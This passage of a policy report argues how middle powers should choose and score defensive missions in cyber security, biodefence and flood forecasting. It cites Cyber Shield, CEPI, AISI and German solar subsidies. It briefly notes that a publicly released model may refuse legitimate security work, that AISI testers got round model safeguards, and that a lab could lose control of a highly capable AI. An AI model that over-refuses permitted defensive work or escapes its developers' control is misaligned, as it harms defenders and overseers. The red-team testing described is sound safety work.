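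Cyber Shield is a programme for "agentic detection, analysis and response" (NCSC, *Cyber Shield*, 2026). AI agents would spot an attack, work out what was happening and help to contain it. CircleID's *UK Unveils AI Cyber Shield to Counter Machine-Speed Digital Threats* reports that the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lead the programme, and that automated repair is a later aim. The NCSC will first test the tools with government and critical industries, then move towards commercial products. Each organisation would control its own agents, according to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*.

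Local control is sensible because a hospital knows which machines keep patients alive. But it also means Cyber Shield will protect only organisations with staff who can supervise an agent. A small supplier will probably need another company to supervise the agent for it.

The timetable is a larger problem. GCHQ hoped to have its national defence system running within five years, according to ITPro's *UK wants an AI-powered anti-hacking system*. But NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. If both estimates are right, some infrastructure would be exposed for three years before the full system arrived. The programme could shorten the gap by giving a few hospitals and utilities a simple tool in the first year, such as one that isolates infected office computers.

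Galbraith (2026) argues in *UK's £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem* that both programmes depend on execution as well as technology. The NERV Centre should therefore report the median time from finding a flaw to installing the repair, and the share of serious flaws still open after 30 days, with separate figures for hospitals, utilities and small suppliers. If the flaws are equally serious, a centre that finds 500 and gets 450 repaired has done more than one that finds 1,000 and gets 400 repaired.

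The best measure of Cyber Shield is whether it stops realistic attacks. In November the NCSC launched a scheme in which trusted companies simulate attacks on critical organisations. Testers could compare organisations that have Cyber Shield with similar ones still waiting for it, recording how long each takes to notice and contain an intrusion. AISI could get an earlier answer by repeating the Zero Energy test with a Cyber Shield agent defending the network.

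### Trusted access for cyber defenders

Defenders need capable models to do this work, and *Asymmetry by Design* recommends matching access to risk. Developers would promote low-risk tools widely, perhaps by subsidising or publishing them. They would manage access to more dangerous tools by checking users' identities and monitoring what they do. They would deny access to the most dangerous tools by default, with exceptions for a few closely supervised defenders.

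The right level also depends on how much damage a failure at the organisation would cause and whether its staff can use the tool safely. The study describes three types of defender.

| Type of defender | Example | Suitable access |
|---|---|---|
| Keystone defenders, whose work protects many others | A major software supplier | Early access to powerful models |
| Critical organisations with little security expertise | A rural hospital or small water company | A simpler tool, or help from a trusted provider |
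| Less critical groups that multiply others' efforts | Independent researchers and security start-ups | Vetted access with monitoring |

One of the study's proposed schemes would let a government or another tightly controlled operator run a frontier model and use it to test other organisations' defences. A small hospital, for example, would receive a list of problems and help fixing them, while the model stayed with the operator.

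Trusted access is useful partly because it gives defenders more time. AISI describes the gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models.

Open-weight models have matched the cyber performance of frontier models from four months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. One AISI test cost about $85 with a leading closed model and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a hospital takes two months to install a patch, a four-month lead leaves only two months to find the flaw and write the patch. Without faster installation, defenders would lose much of the advantage of early access to frontier models.

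### Middle powers without access

When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations. Chatham House warned in June that most middle powers were "locked out" of the strongest cyber models. Britain was a partial exception because AISI could test Mythos. Anthropic and OpenAI had also offered access to the European Union. Elsewhere, governments and central banks risked depending on American companies for their security without being able to examine the models.

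OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public in November with safeguards in place. AISI had switched these off for its test. A defender in an excluded country can now use the model, but it may refuse the security work the defender most needs. The main question is now who can use the strongest models with fewer restrictions.

Lacking special access matters less for some missions than for others. The British pilot found that many models near the frontier scan code about equally well if engineers organise the task properly. A country without special access can therefore still run a useful find-and-repair mission, move to safer languages and replace its cryptography. It would be at a greater disadvantage in testing hardened networks, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and the two newer models always succeeded.

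One of the two responses Chatham House describes for middle powers is to align with the United States or China, perhaps by offering a company energy, public data or favourable treatment in return for access to its models. This may suit some countries, but it does not guarantee them the best models in a crisis because, as with biology models, the supplier can still withdraw access.

Chatham House prefers coordination among middle powers, which could strengthen an existing network for sharing information about AI risks, whose members include Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, and set up cross-border rapid response teams. They could also bargain jointly with AI companies, since these companies want customers' trust and don't want the systems they sell into to collapse. Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host emergency channels between governments.

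A joint request would be more persuasive if it included a plan for using the models. Ten countries could ask for one supervised testing service for their hospitals and utilities, with agreed limits on its use and several months' notice before the developer withdraws. The developer could secure this service more easily than ten separate installations, and countries with few specialists could share them. Each country would still need its own people to fix the problems that testing finds.

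## Estimating a country's effect on the global balance

A middle power that bargains alone has little influence over AI companies, because its spending on AI is tiny compared with theirs. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, calculates that five American companies expect to invest up to $828bn in total in 2026: $220bn at Amazon, up to $205bn at Alphabet, about $170bn at Microsoft, up to $145bn at Meta and up to $88bn at SpaceX. Some of this will pay for warehouses and rockets, but data centres and chips account for much of the growth.

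The largest public programme in the table is a European Union tender for up to seven very large AI data centres, described in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The shares are rough because the amounts cover different periods.

| Public programme | Amount | Share of $828bn |
|---|---|---|
| EU data centres, total from the EU and its members | Up to €10bn ($11.7bn) | 1.4% |
| Britain's main AI programmes, per year if spread over four years | About £1.3bn ($1.7bn) | 0.2% |
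| Britain's itemised package of 24 October 2026 | £621m ($0.8bn) | 0.1% |
| South Korea's K-Moonshot in 2027 | 500bn won ($0.35bn) | 0.04% |

At that rate, the five companies spend the equivalent of Britain's October package in less than nine hours.

The gap in computing power is similar. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States, about 10% to China and the remaining 18% to all other countries. The gap is still widening, as the American share was 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Counting by location also overstates how much computing power other countries control, because American companies own some of the chips in data centres abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned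 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

Figures for single middle powers are scarce. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. It found no major publicly known site in operation in Australia, Italy or South Korea. However, a country without a listed site may still have useful machines, because public lists are far from complete. The data set behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of world capacity.

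### Why lead time is a better measure

Brookings doubts that separate national programmes costing a few billion dollars each can change the balance of power much. This is convincing for a race to build the best models, but a few million dollars could still matter for a defence that hardly anybody funds. If the whole world spent $25m a year on software that spots unfamiliar pathogens in sewage, one country could double the field's budget by adding another $25m, which is 0.003% of what the five companies invest.

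A country can fund a large share of a small field and still achieve little. Doubling the budget might deliver the software two years sooner if researchers lacked money, but hardly any sooner if they were all waiting for samples from the next outbreak. An adviser should therefore compare missions by estimating how many years of lead time each would gain.

The estimate starts with what other people would do. Say there is a 50% chance that a company delivers the software in 2031 anyway, and a 50% chance that nobody delivers it before 2037. A national mission could deliver it in 2030 and has a 60% chance of working. If it works, the world gains one year in the first case and seven in the second, or four on average. Allowing for the chance of failure:

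expected lead time gained = 0.6 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 7) = 2.4 years

Seven eighths of this gain comes from the case in which nobody else acts. If the company's chance of delivering in 2031 were 90%, the expected gain would fall to just under one year. The estimate therefore depends most on the company's chance of delivering, which officials usually know much less about than their own timetable. They can estimate that chance better by asking companies and other funders directly, and by checking whether anybody has hired a team.

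Lead time becomes protection only when people use the defence. A simple estimate of the harm avoided is:

lead time gained × harm per year × share of harm the defence prevents × uptake

A hypothetical disease kills 100 people a year in the country paying for the mission and 9,900 elsewhere. The mission makes a defence available two years earlier, and the defence halves deaths among people whose health services use it. Over those two years, 60% uptake at home saves 60 lives, while only 5% uptake abroad saves another 495. A mission that spends a little of its budget on translation, free licences and training for foreign health agencies could therefore have a far larger effect on the world than one that perfects the product for hospitals at home.

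### How national work reaches other countries

National missions can help other countries in four main ways:

- **Earlier arrival.** The country pays for a defence that nobody else was about to build, and others buy or copy it sooner.
- **Free public goods.** It publishes something that anyone can use, as ECMWF does with its weather model.
- **Guaranteed early demand.** It promises to buy a new product at a high price, which gives manufacturers a reason to expand and improve it.
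- **Tests and standards.** It develops a way to check a product or model, and companies or foreign governments adopt it.

Free publication is a weaker choice if the product also helps attackers, because the harm they cause sooner has to be subtracted from the benefit. With early demand, a government may pay for production that companies had already planned. Moretti and colleagues found that public research money tends to attract private money, which suggests that research funding does not usually pay for work companies had already planned. Officials should still check for this in fields where companies have products close to sale.

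Even a defence that arrives early may not last. Suppose a national mission delivers a filter for malicious software in 2031 instead of 2034, but attackers find a way round it in 2032. The filter arrives three years sooner, but the mission adds only one year of protection. Paying people to keep updating the filter may be worth more than delivering the first version sooner. Clean air and backup power stay useful for longer, because it is much harder for an attacker to make them obsolete with a new pathogen or software flaw.

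### What German solar subsidies achieved

Solar power is the strongest historical example of one middle power's spending changing what the rest of the world buys. Germany guaranteed owners of solar panels a fixed price for their electricity, well above what other power stations received. This policy, called a feed-in tariff, led people to buy panels that would otherwise have been too expensive, and manufacturers competed for their orders.

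It is difficult to isolate Germany's effect because Japan, the United States and China also subsidised solar power, and Chinese manufacturers received subsidies of their own. Gerarden (2022), in *Demanding Innovation*, deals with this by building a model of the industry and removing one country's subsidies from it. He proceeds in four steps:

1. He takes sales, prices and subsidies from 2010 to 2015 for Germany, Japan, the United States and the rest of the world, and data on 15 manufacturers with about 70% of the conventional market.
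2. He measures innovation by efficiency, the share of sunlight that a panel turns into electricity. A more efficient panel needs less material for the same power, so it is cheaper to make.
3. He estimates how strongly subsidies raise demand and how much efficiency lowers costs. He infers what it costs a company to improve its panels from how often companies chose to do so.
4. He simulates the industry without the German subsidies and compares the result with what happened.

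In the simulation, companies that lose their subsidised German customers improve their panels less. Their costs stay higher, so people in other countries buy fewer panels. Gerarden estimates that 86% of the extra solar capacity from innovation induced by the German subsidies was outside Germany.

The 86% figure describes where one kind of benefit went, not how much of the fall in solar prices Germany caused. Better efficiency explains only 3% to 32% of the fall in manufacturers' costs over the period, and cheaper silicon and the expansion of Chinese factories also mattered. The result also relies on the assumption that efficient manufacturers had no other hidden cost advantage. But the data begin in 2010, after Germany had created a large market, so the model omits earlier years, when Germany's effect may have been greater.

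Gerarden also simulated a world in which no country subsidised buyers. If manufacturers' technology had stayed as it was, people would have installed 51% less solar capacity. The reduction was 78% when he let manufacturers respond by innovating less. Counting only the panels a subsidy pays for would therefore miss about a third of the effect. The same could be true of buying air filters or pathogen sensors, if suppliers use the orders to improve the product.

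The German programme was expensive. Energy Transition's *How Germany helped bring down the cost of PV* (2016), from a website sympathetic to the policy, puts spending on solar power at about €10bn a year, not far below the €12.5bn Germany spent on development aid in 2014. That annual spending is roughly 14 times Britain's whole October package. Electricity from new panels cost about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour by then, but Germany was still paying close to 50 cents for power from panels installed before 2009.

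Germany could probably have bought more solar power for the money. *How Cost-Effective Were Subsidies for Solar Energy in Germany?* (von Ditfurth and Rausch, 2025) finds that homeowners and landlords gave little weight to payments far in the future, and recommends help with the purchase price instead. A hospital with a tight annual budget may behave the same way, so a government that wants hospitals to install filters or replace old equipment should probably pay part of the cost upfront.

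### Whether biodefence and cyber defence have similar markets

People wanted electricity whether or not they worried about the climate, so solar panels had a potential mass market from the start. Manufacturers could sell nearly the same panel everywhere, and no adversary was trying to make it fail.

Among biological defences, air cleaners, masks and pocket virus tests come closest to this. They are standard products, useful every winter, and factories can learn to make them more cheaply. Suppose the price of a new air cleaner falls by 20% each time the total number ever sold doubles, as the price of solar modules did. Halving the price would then take about 3.1 doublings, which means raising total sales to 8.6 times their current level. If the world has bought a million air cleaners so far and the price is now £500, buyers would need to purchase another 7.6 million, at a total cost of about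 £2.4bn as the price falls.

That is nearly six times the £415m for AI security in Britain's October package, though the buyers would also get 7.6 million air cleaners. Six countries could share the cost and equip their own schools. If the world had already bought 100 million, the same approach would require buying another 760 million, so guaranteed demand suits new products much better than established ones. A product that is already cheap needs a buyer, an installer and perhaps a building regulation, but an order from one more country will not lower its price much.

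Vaccines fit the solar model poorly. Each disease needs its own product, and a factory cannot get better at making a vaccine that nobody orders until an outbreak. But manufacturers can learn by using the same production method repeatedly, such as the one for mRNA vaccines, so a government could order small batches against different viruses to keep staff and equipment ready. This would shorten the delay in an emergency more reliably than it would lower the price.

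Software differs more fundamentally because copying a patch costs almost nothing, so there is no manufacturing cost to bring down. Most of the expense is in finding the flaw and installing the repair, and a hospital in another country still has to do the installation itself. But if several governments refused to buy pumps, routers or scanners that cannot switch to new cryptography, manufacturers would probably find it cheaper to redesign their products than to maintain two versions. Buyers in countries with no such rule would then get the safer equipment too.

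### What CEPI and the AI Security Institute changed

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) is a test case for whether middle powers can speed up a defence that has no mass market. It began in 2017 with money from Norway, Germany, Japan and two foundations, the Gates Foundation and Wellcome, to develop vaccines against diseases that drug companies neglect. On 23 January 2020, less than two weeks after scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus, CEPI announced funding for three vaccine projects.

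One of them was Moderna's. CEPI paid to make the doses for the first trial, and the first volunteer received one on 16 March. The U.S. government then paid for most of Moderna's development. The other two projects, at Inovio and the University of Queensland, did not produce a widely used vaccine, and Pfizer and BioNTech brought out the first authorised mRNA vaccine without CEPI's money. CEPI probably had only a small effect on when the first good vaccine arrived, because much richer funders joined within weeks.

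CEPI may have mattered more to the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine. In 2018 it funded Oxford's work on a vaccine against MERS, a related coronavirus, and the team used the same method against COVID-19. Nobody can say exactly how many months this saved, since the British government had also supported the research. CEPI's funding could make a larger difference for Lassa fever and Nipah virus, because vaccines against them have almost no market in rich countries. If CEPI stopped funding these vaccines, another sponsor might not appear for years.

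Britain's AI Security Institute shows how a country can influence companies through testing. Founded in November 2023, it tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, sometimes before release. In 2025 its testers, working with their American counterparts, found ways round the safeguards on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies then strengthened those safeguards, which benefited customers in every country. The institute also publishes Inspect, free software for testing models, which researchers and institutes abroad now use.

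Some of this would have happened without Britain. The United States announced its own institute in the same week, and an American research group had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea later set up similar bodies, but Britain's example was only one of their reasons. The best evidence of Britain's effect is the specific flaws that companies fixed after British tests. Even those fixes may have come only months earlier than they otherwise would have, because other testers or attackers would probably have found some of the same flaws.

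The institute's influence also depends on the companies' consent. It can show that a safeguard fails, and its cyber range results gave every government warning of what new models can do, but it can't make a laboratory in California delay a release.

### Whether middle powers can shape frontier development

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that middle powers should stop trying to control how American and Chinese companies develop AI. He points to the European Union's AI Act, whose enforcement has been repeatedly delayed, and to a call at the United Nations for "red lines" on AI, which he thinks most people with real power over AI have never heard of. If a foreign rule became costly, an American company could ask its government to retaliate.

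The AI Security Institute's record shows that middle powers have some influence. Leicht himself calls the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI an effective tool for applying the law, though he doubts it will be enforced once it becomes a burden. Both cases would make sense if companies accept foreign help with fixing flaws but resist foreign control over how fast or how far they go. In that case, middle powers would have some influence over safeguards but very little over the pace of development.

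Leicht bases his case for defence on national interest rather than altruism. He expects criminals and terrorists to target rich middle powers, whose governments have focused less on AI than Washington has. These governments cannot regulate the models effectively, so they have to protect the people and systems that attackers would target. European and East Asian countries are also rearming, so money and political support are available. He warns that no middle power will want to pay for defences meant to let American AI development go faster, which makes national interest the better argument for a minister to use.

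This seems right about politics, but countries that consider only their national interest will underfund some of the most valuable work. In the earlier example, 495 of the 555 lives saved were abroad. A treasury that counted only its own citizens would count 60 lives saved. It might reject the mission, or fund the product but not the translation and training that made it useful elsewhere. A group of countries can reduce this problem by sharing the cost, as CEPI's funders do.

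This argument is also in tension with another of Leicht's essays, where he writes that middle powers' safety from AI threats "hinges on access to foreign top-tier defensive capabilities". Brookings describes how fragile this access can be. In June 2026 a U.S. export-control directive required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A national mission that ran entirely on either model would have stopped.

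Leicht argues that middle powers should make themselves useful to the leading powers. He advises them to buy enough computing power to run important models at home and otherwise to concentrate on the physical industries that AI progress will need, such as chip-making equipment, robots and factories. A country could then trade its contribution for protection and access to models. By this logic, vaccine manufacturing looks especially attractive for defence. It would do much more than a grant for another language model, because it protects the country's own population, helps others in an outbreak and gives an AI company's home government a reason to keep cooperating.

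Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations concerned with catastrophic AI risks, take the opposite position and want middle powers to use their collective leverage over frontier development. Leicht, who rejects the plan but praises its honesty, says it would include threatening to sabotage critical digital infrastructure in an allied country.

The best argument for the plan is that defensive missions, such as developing vaccines and patching hospital software, would do little to stop a laboratory from losing control of an AI system far more capable than people. Someone who thinks such a loss of control is likely could reasonably prefer a small chance of slowing development to a large chance of better flood warnings. Middle powers also have leverage, because Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, wafers and high-bandwidth memory that the American AI industry needs.

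Using that leverage would be extremely hard. Leicht thinks any member that abandoned the coalition would be greatly rewarded. If ten countries each have a 90% chance of holding firm, the chance that all ten do is only 35%. A coalition of the few countries that control essential parts of the chip supply would be easier to hold together, but its members would face the full force of American retaliation. Brookings supports cooperation among middle powers but advises against using these supplies to apply pressure, because that would invite confrontation.

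No middle-power coalition has tried anything like this, so it has no track record, and the weaker attempts that Leicht describes are discouraging. The two strategies would also be difficult to combine, since a government that threatens an American company's infrastructure cannot expect trusted access to that company's best models. Sharing test results and preparing for an international agreement would be much easier to combine with defensive missions.

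### Whether defence has to succeed everywhere

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubt that every domain can be defended as AI spreads. If terrorists who are willing to die obtain very capable AI, the threat of retaliation will not deter them, so defenders will have to block each weapon directly. Barnett and Scher think some weapons, especially biological ones, may be much easier to build than to stop. They prefer an international ability to halt dangerous AI development.

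A small calculation shows why the requirement is so strict. Suppose society must withstand five kinds of catastrophic attack, and its defence against each has an independent 90% chance of holding. The chance that all five hold is 59%. If the biological defence has only a 20% chance, the total drops to 13%, and even perfect defences against the other four would raise it only to 20%.

The same calculation can guide funders. With biology at 20%, raising it to 30% increases the chance that all five defences hold by almost seven percentage points, while raising one of the others from 90% to 95% increases it by less than one. If the doubt about defending every domain is justified, a country should spend more of its defensive money on the weakest domain, as long as money can still improve it.

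A mission against ordinary attacks doesn't have to meet this requirement. A hospital that survives an extortion attempt has protected its patients even if another country's defence against pathogens is poor. Barnett and Scher also think that tighter control over supply chains for dangerous technologies would improve the defensive strategy. A middle power could take a modest step of this kind by setting conditions on DNA purchases.

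### Protecting one country and protecting the world

A mission can make one country safer without making the world safer. If British hospitals become difficult to extort, a criminal gang may attack hospitals elsewhere, and part of Britain's gain would then come at other countries' expense. By contrast, a country that detects and contains a disease outbreak protects its neighbours as well. Repairs to shared software also help people abroad, whereas a monitoring service for domestic utilities mostly does not.

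The evidence supports using missions to protect a country's own population much more strongly than using them to shift the global balance. A government can pay for installation, train staff and change its own procurement rules, mostly without foreign cooperation, and it can observe the results. A middle power whose missions had no effect abroad could still justify many of them by the harm they prevent at home.

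Germany's solar subsidies show that one country's spending can have a large effect abroad when manufacturers sell a standard product worldwide. CEPI's work on neglected vaccines and the AI Security Institute's work on repairing particular safeguards provide weaker evidence of the same effect. None of these cases shows that a middle power can shift the overall balance between attackers and defenders, which also depends on what American and Chinese companies build next. A claim of global benefit is most believable for a single defence that few others fund and that foreign users can adopt cheaply, such as open wastewater-analysis software or a vaccine against Nipah.

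## Scoring candidates and setting the mix

A minister with several good defensive missions and too little money for all of them needs a way to compare them. After dropping any that help attackers more than defenders, officials can score the rest with five estimates:

V = p × u × T × R − S

- **p** is the chance that the mission delivers a working defence.
- **u** is uptake, the share of intended defenders who use it.
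- **T** is the lead time gained, in years.
- **R** is the yearly loss that the defence would avert if every intended defender used it.
- **S** is the expected harm from offensive spillover.

V is the expected harm avoided, before subtracting the mission's cost. A tool that nobody installs has a u of zero, so its score is zero at best, and negative if attackers learn anything from it.

The score leaves out the skills a country gains from a mission that fails and does not show who suffers the remaining losses. It also treats each mission separately, although an early warning of an outbreak is worth more to a country that can make vaccines quickly. The inputs can also affect one another. For example, publishing a tool openly may raise both u and S.

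### An invented example

All the inputs in this table are invented, and each mission costs £100m.

| Mission | p | u | T | R | S | V | V minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen detection | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 | £500m | £50m | £150m | £50m |
| Flaw finding | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | £2,000m | £200m | £40m | −£60m |
| Flood forecasting | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | £300m | £0 | £162m | £62m |

Flaw finding comes last, although it would come first if missions were ranked by the size of the loss they address. It gains only six months, fewer than a third of defenders use it, and attackers benefit as well.

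Changing one input at a time shows how fragile this ranking is.

| Change | New V for that mission | Mission in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw finding: uptake rises from 30% to 60% | £280m | Flaw finding |
| Flaw finding: spillover falls from £200m to £50m | £190m | Flaw finding |
| Flaw finding: lead time rises from six months to a year | £280m | Flaw finding |
| Pathogen detection: lead time rises from two years to three | £250m | Pathogen detection |
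| Pathogen detection: lead time falls from two years to one | £50m | Flood forecasting |
| Flood forecasting: lead time falls from a year to six months | £81m | Pathogen detection |

Pathogen detection would rank above flood forecasting with only about six more weeks of lead time. Nobody can estimate lead time that precisely, so officials should treat the two as tied. Flaw finding needs 37.5% uptake to cover its cost and just over 45% to rank first.

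Doubling p, u, T or R has the same effect on V, but a mission's designers cannot change all four equally easily. Flaw finding already has an 80% chance of delivery, and R depends mostly on the threat. Uptake and spillover are easier to change, for example by paying hospitals to install repairs and keeping each flaw private until a patch is ready. A low score may therefore be a reason to redesign a mission before rejecting it.

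The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its guidance on appraising public spending, uses the term "switching value" for the point at which an option stops being worthwhile. It also tells officials to correct for optimism, because projects tend to cost more, take longer and achieve less than planners expect. The correction matters here because if all three missions arrived six months late, pathogen detection would only break even and the other two would cost more than they were worth.

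For British officials, R would leave out lives saved abroad, because the guidance normally counts only benefits to UK residents. The guidance also warns against using a single measure to compare proposals with different objectives, and HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) states that the Treasury does not allocate money that way. This is a fair objection to ranking a mission that saves lives against one that keeps services running. The score is more useful for finding the estimates that matter most and improving weak designs than for dividing up a budget.

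### Why rare catastrophes defeat the arithmetic

For some missions, most of R comes from rare events. In *Pandemic risk*, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017) estimate that influenza pandemics cost the world about $500bn a year on average, including the value of lives lost. Most of this comes from rare, severe pandemics.

Suppose ordinary outbreaks account for £100m of the £500m in the detection example. The other £400m comes from a 1-in-5,000 chance each year of a pandemic in which the system would avert £2tn of losses, so four-fifths of the score depends on that chance.

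| Yearly chance of the severe pandemic | R | V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | £2,100m | £790m |
| 1 in 5,000 | £500m | £150m |
| 1 in 50,000 | £140m | £6m |

Historical records cannot show which row is right. The chance of a century without such a pandemic is about 90% in the first row, 98% in the second and 99.8% in the third, so officials should expect to see none in a century, whichever row is right.

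Expert judgement also leaves the size of these risks uncertain. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, uses a tournament in which 170 people, about half of them subject experts and half forecasters with good records, debated such risks and revised their estimates. The median expert estimate of the chance that, by 2100, an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period was about 10%, compared with 4% among forecasters. Clancy calculates that the experts' estimates of the yearly risk of human extinction were 140 times as high as the forecasters'. The two groups disagreed far more about this most extreme outcome, which can dominate an average.

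*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when averages are this unreliable. Harm can also grow faster than the number of infections, because once hospitals are full, patients with other illnesses die too. Multiplying uptake by a fixed yearly loss misses this effect. A defence that half the population uses might avert much more than half the harm if it keeps hospitals from filling up.

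Floods share some of this problem. Jo and Ko (2014), in *Large Variance and Fat Tail of Damage by Natural Disaster*, find that a few extreme events also account for much of the damage from American tornadoes, and conclude that standard cost-benefit analysis would be unreliable for disaster prevention. The £300m for flood forecasting is therefore less certain than it looks, though frequent floods at least give officials some data.

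Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, describe a different difficulty that arises when prevention is very expensive. In one of their examples, each of two catastrophes would halve future consumption. Society would give up 40% of its consumption to avert either one alone, but only 60% to avert both. If each costs 35% to avert, both projects look worthwhile separately, yet society does best by averting only one. Paying for the first leaves people poorer, so a second sacrifice hurts them more. Martin and Pindyck accept that the usual rule works for small projects such as a dam. A £100m mission costs about 0.003% of Britain's yearly income, so it is easily small enough for the usual rule to apply.

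Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, defend cost-benefit analysis. They argue that it already justifies much more spending on prevention, even without counting future generations. They consider a package of American measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400bn over a decade. Their calculation has four steps:

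1. They assume that the package cuts the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade.
2. Each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the package saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
3. At $7m per life, the low end of the range that the U.S. Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27tn.
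4. They treat the whole benefit as arriving after ten years and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646bn.

The package passes comfortably, and most of the choices behind the estimate are cautious. But the 0.1-point reduction in the first step is a judgement, and the package would fail if the true reduction were below about 0.06 points. A country with a fifth of America's population would gain only about a fifth as much from the same reduction in global risk, or roughly $130bn. It could justify paying for a share of the package, but not all of it.

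Their argument about ordinary pandemics is more convincing because it doesn't depend on unprecedented events. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16tn, so reducing the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32bn a year. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2023) puts that yearly chance at 2% to 3%, so prevention would have to remove only about a tenth of the risk or less to achieve that reduction.

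Cost-benefit analysis can therefore show that a mission is worth funding for the kinds of events that have happened before, but it is unreliable for ranking missions that would mainly prevent unprecedented ones.

### What to put beside the score

Officials should replace single numbers with ranges. In the next table, which continues the invented example, the chance of a severe pandemic varies as above. Uptake for flaw finding runs from 15% to 60%, and its spillover from £400m down to £100m. The lead time for flood forecasting runs from six to 18 months.

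| Mission | Lowest V | Central V | Highest V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen detection | £6m | £150m | £790m |
| Flaw finding | −£280m | £40m | £380m |
| Flood forecasting | £81m | £162m | £243m |

The central scores did not show how the three candidates differ. Flood forecasting now looks like a fairly safe investment. Pathogen detection looks more like insurance, since it may return little but could be worth far more than it costs. Flaw finding is the only one that could do more harm than good, even before counting its cost.

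A range can still leave out the worst outcomes, so a portfolio also needs a limit on spillover. A mission with £900m of expected benefits and £700m of expected spillover would score £200m, more than any of the three missions above. But the £700m might represent a 1-in-10,000 chance of helping someone cause £7tn of harm, and no minister should accept that risk for a better score.

A sensible rule would reject any mission that gives a plausible attacker substantial help with a mass-casualty attack, whatever its benefits. For lesser harms, the rule could cap spillover at a share of expected benefits, such as a third. Pathogen detection would pass, with spillover at 25% of its benefits, but flaw finding, at 83%, would need a redesign. Any cap is somewhat arbitrary, but ministers should set it before they see the scores, so that they can't choose it to protect a favourite project.

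The portfolio should also contain missions that would fail for different reasons. If the three missions are independent, the chance that none delivers is 1.2% (0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1). If all three also depend on one foreign model, and there is a 20% chance that the supplier withdraws it, the chance that none delivers rises to about 21%. Missions can also share a weakness in uptake. If the same overworked hospital IT staff must install all three tools, the tools may go unused and protect nobody, even if they work perfectly.

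### Lessons from the Genesis Mission

Scores do not show how many missions a government can manage. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, addressed this in mid-2026 in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*. IFP supports the U.S. programme but thinks 26 challenges are too many, and points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal.

The Department of Energy had invited teams to apply for $294m to work on the challenges. The invitation listed 21 priority areas that only partly matched the 26 challenges. Splitting the money evenly would give each area $14m, while funding only five areas would give each about $59m. IFP notes that some organisations expect to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to bring AI into a single new field of research.

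IFP also wants outcomes that Congress can check. The challenge on nuclear energy meets this standard because it aims to at least double the speed of development and cut operating costs by more than half. Defensive missions can have equally clear targets:

- **Pathogen detection:** recognise an unfamiliar virus by the time it has infected 0.1% of a city.
- **Flaw finding:** get serious flaws repaired in 90% of hospitals within 30 days.
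- **Flood forecasting:** get 60% of the people at risk to act on a warning.

The first target needs to be tested in a realistic exercise, because waiting for a new pandemic would take too long. Without such exercises, a demand for measurable outcomes would favour missions against common problems over missions against rare ones.

IFP's other test is whether the government adds something that industry does not. IFP recommends basic science, classified research and problems that need national coordination, such as the electricity grid. This test is a quick way to check lead time. AI companies already sell tools that find software flaws, so another public tool might gain only a few months. But few companies will coordinate repairs across hundreds of hospitals, so a mission that did this could gain years.

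Narrowing the list is politically risky, because laboratories that lose out have allies in Congress. IFP would let existing work continue and allow every laboratory to compete for the chosen goals. It also wants the department to keep funding basic research outside the mission, because small early grants contributed to later advances such as CRISPR gene editing.

By October the programme's first-year cohort had reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). Many projects can serve a few goals, so this number does not show whether the department has narrowed its priorities. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) writes that the mission's head, Darío Gil, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission. Any government that pays for missions from existing budgets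 should publish which work it cut, since the value of that work is part of a mission's cost.

IFP's three tests do not favour defence by themselves. A programme to design nuclear weapons faster could pass all of them. IFP writes in *Preparing for Launch* that it applies ideas from differential technology development and defensive acceleration, but a government that wants to favour defence would have to add a fourth test for it.

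### The case for growth missions

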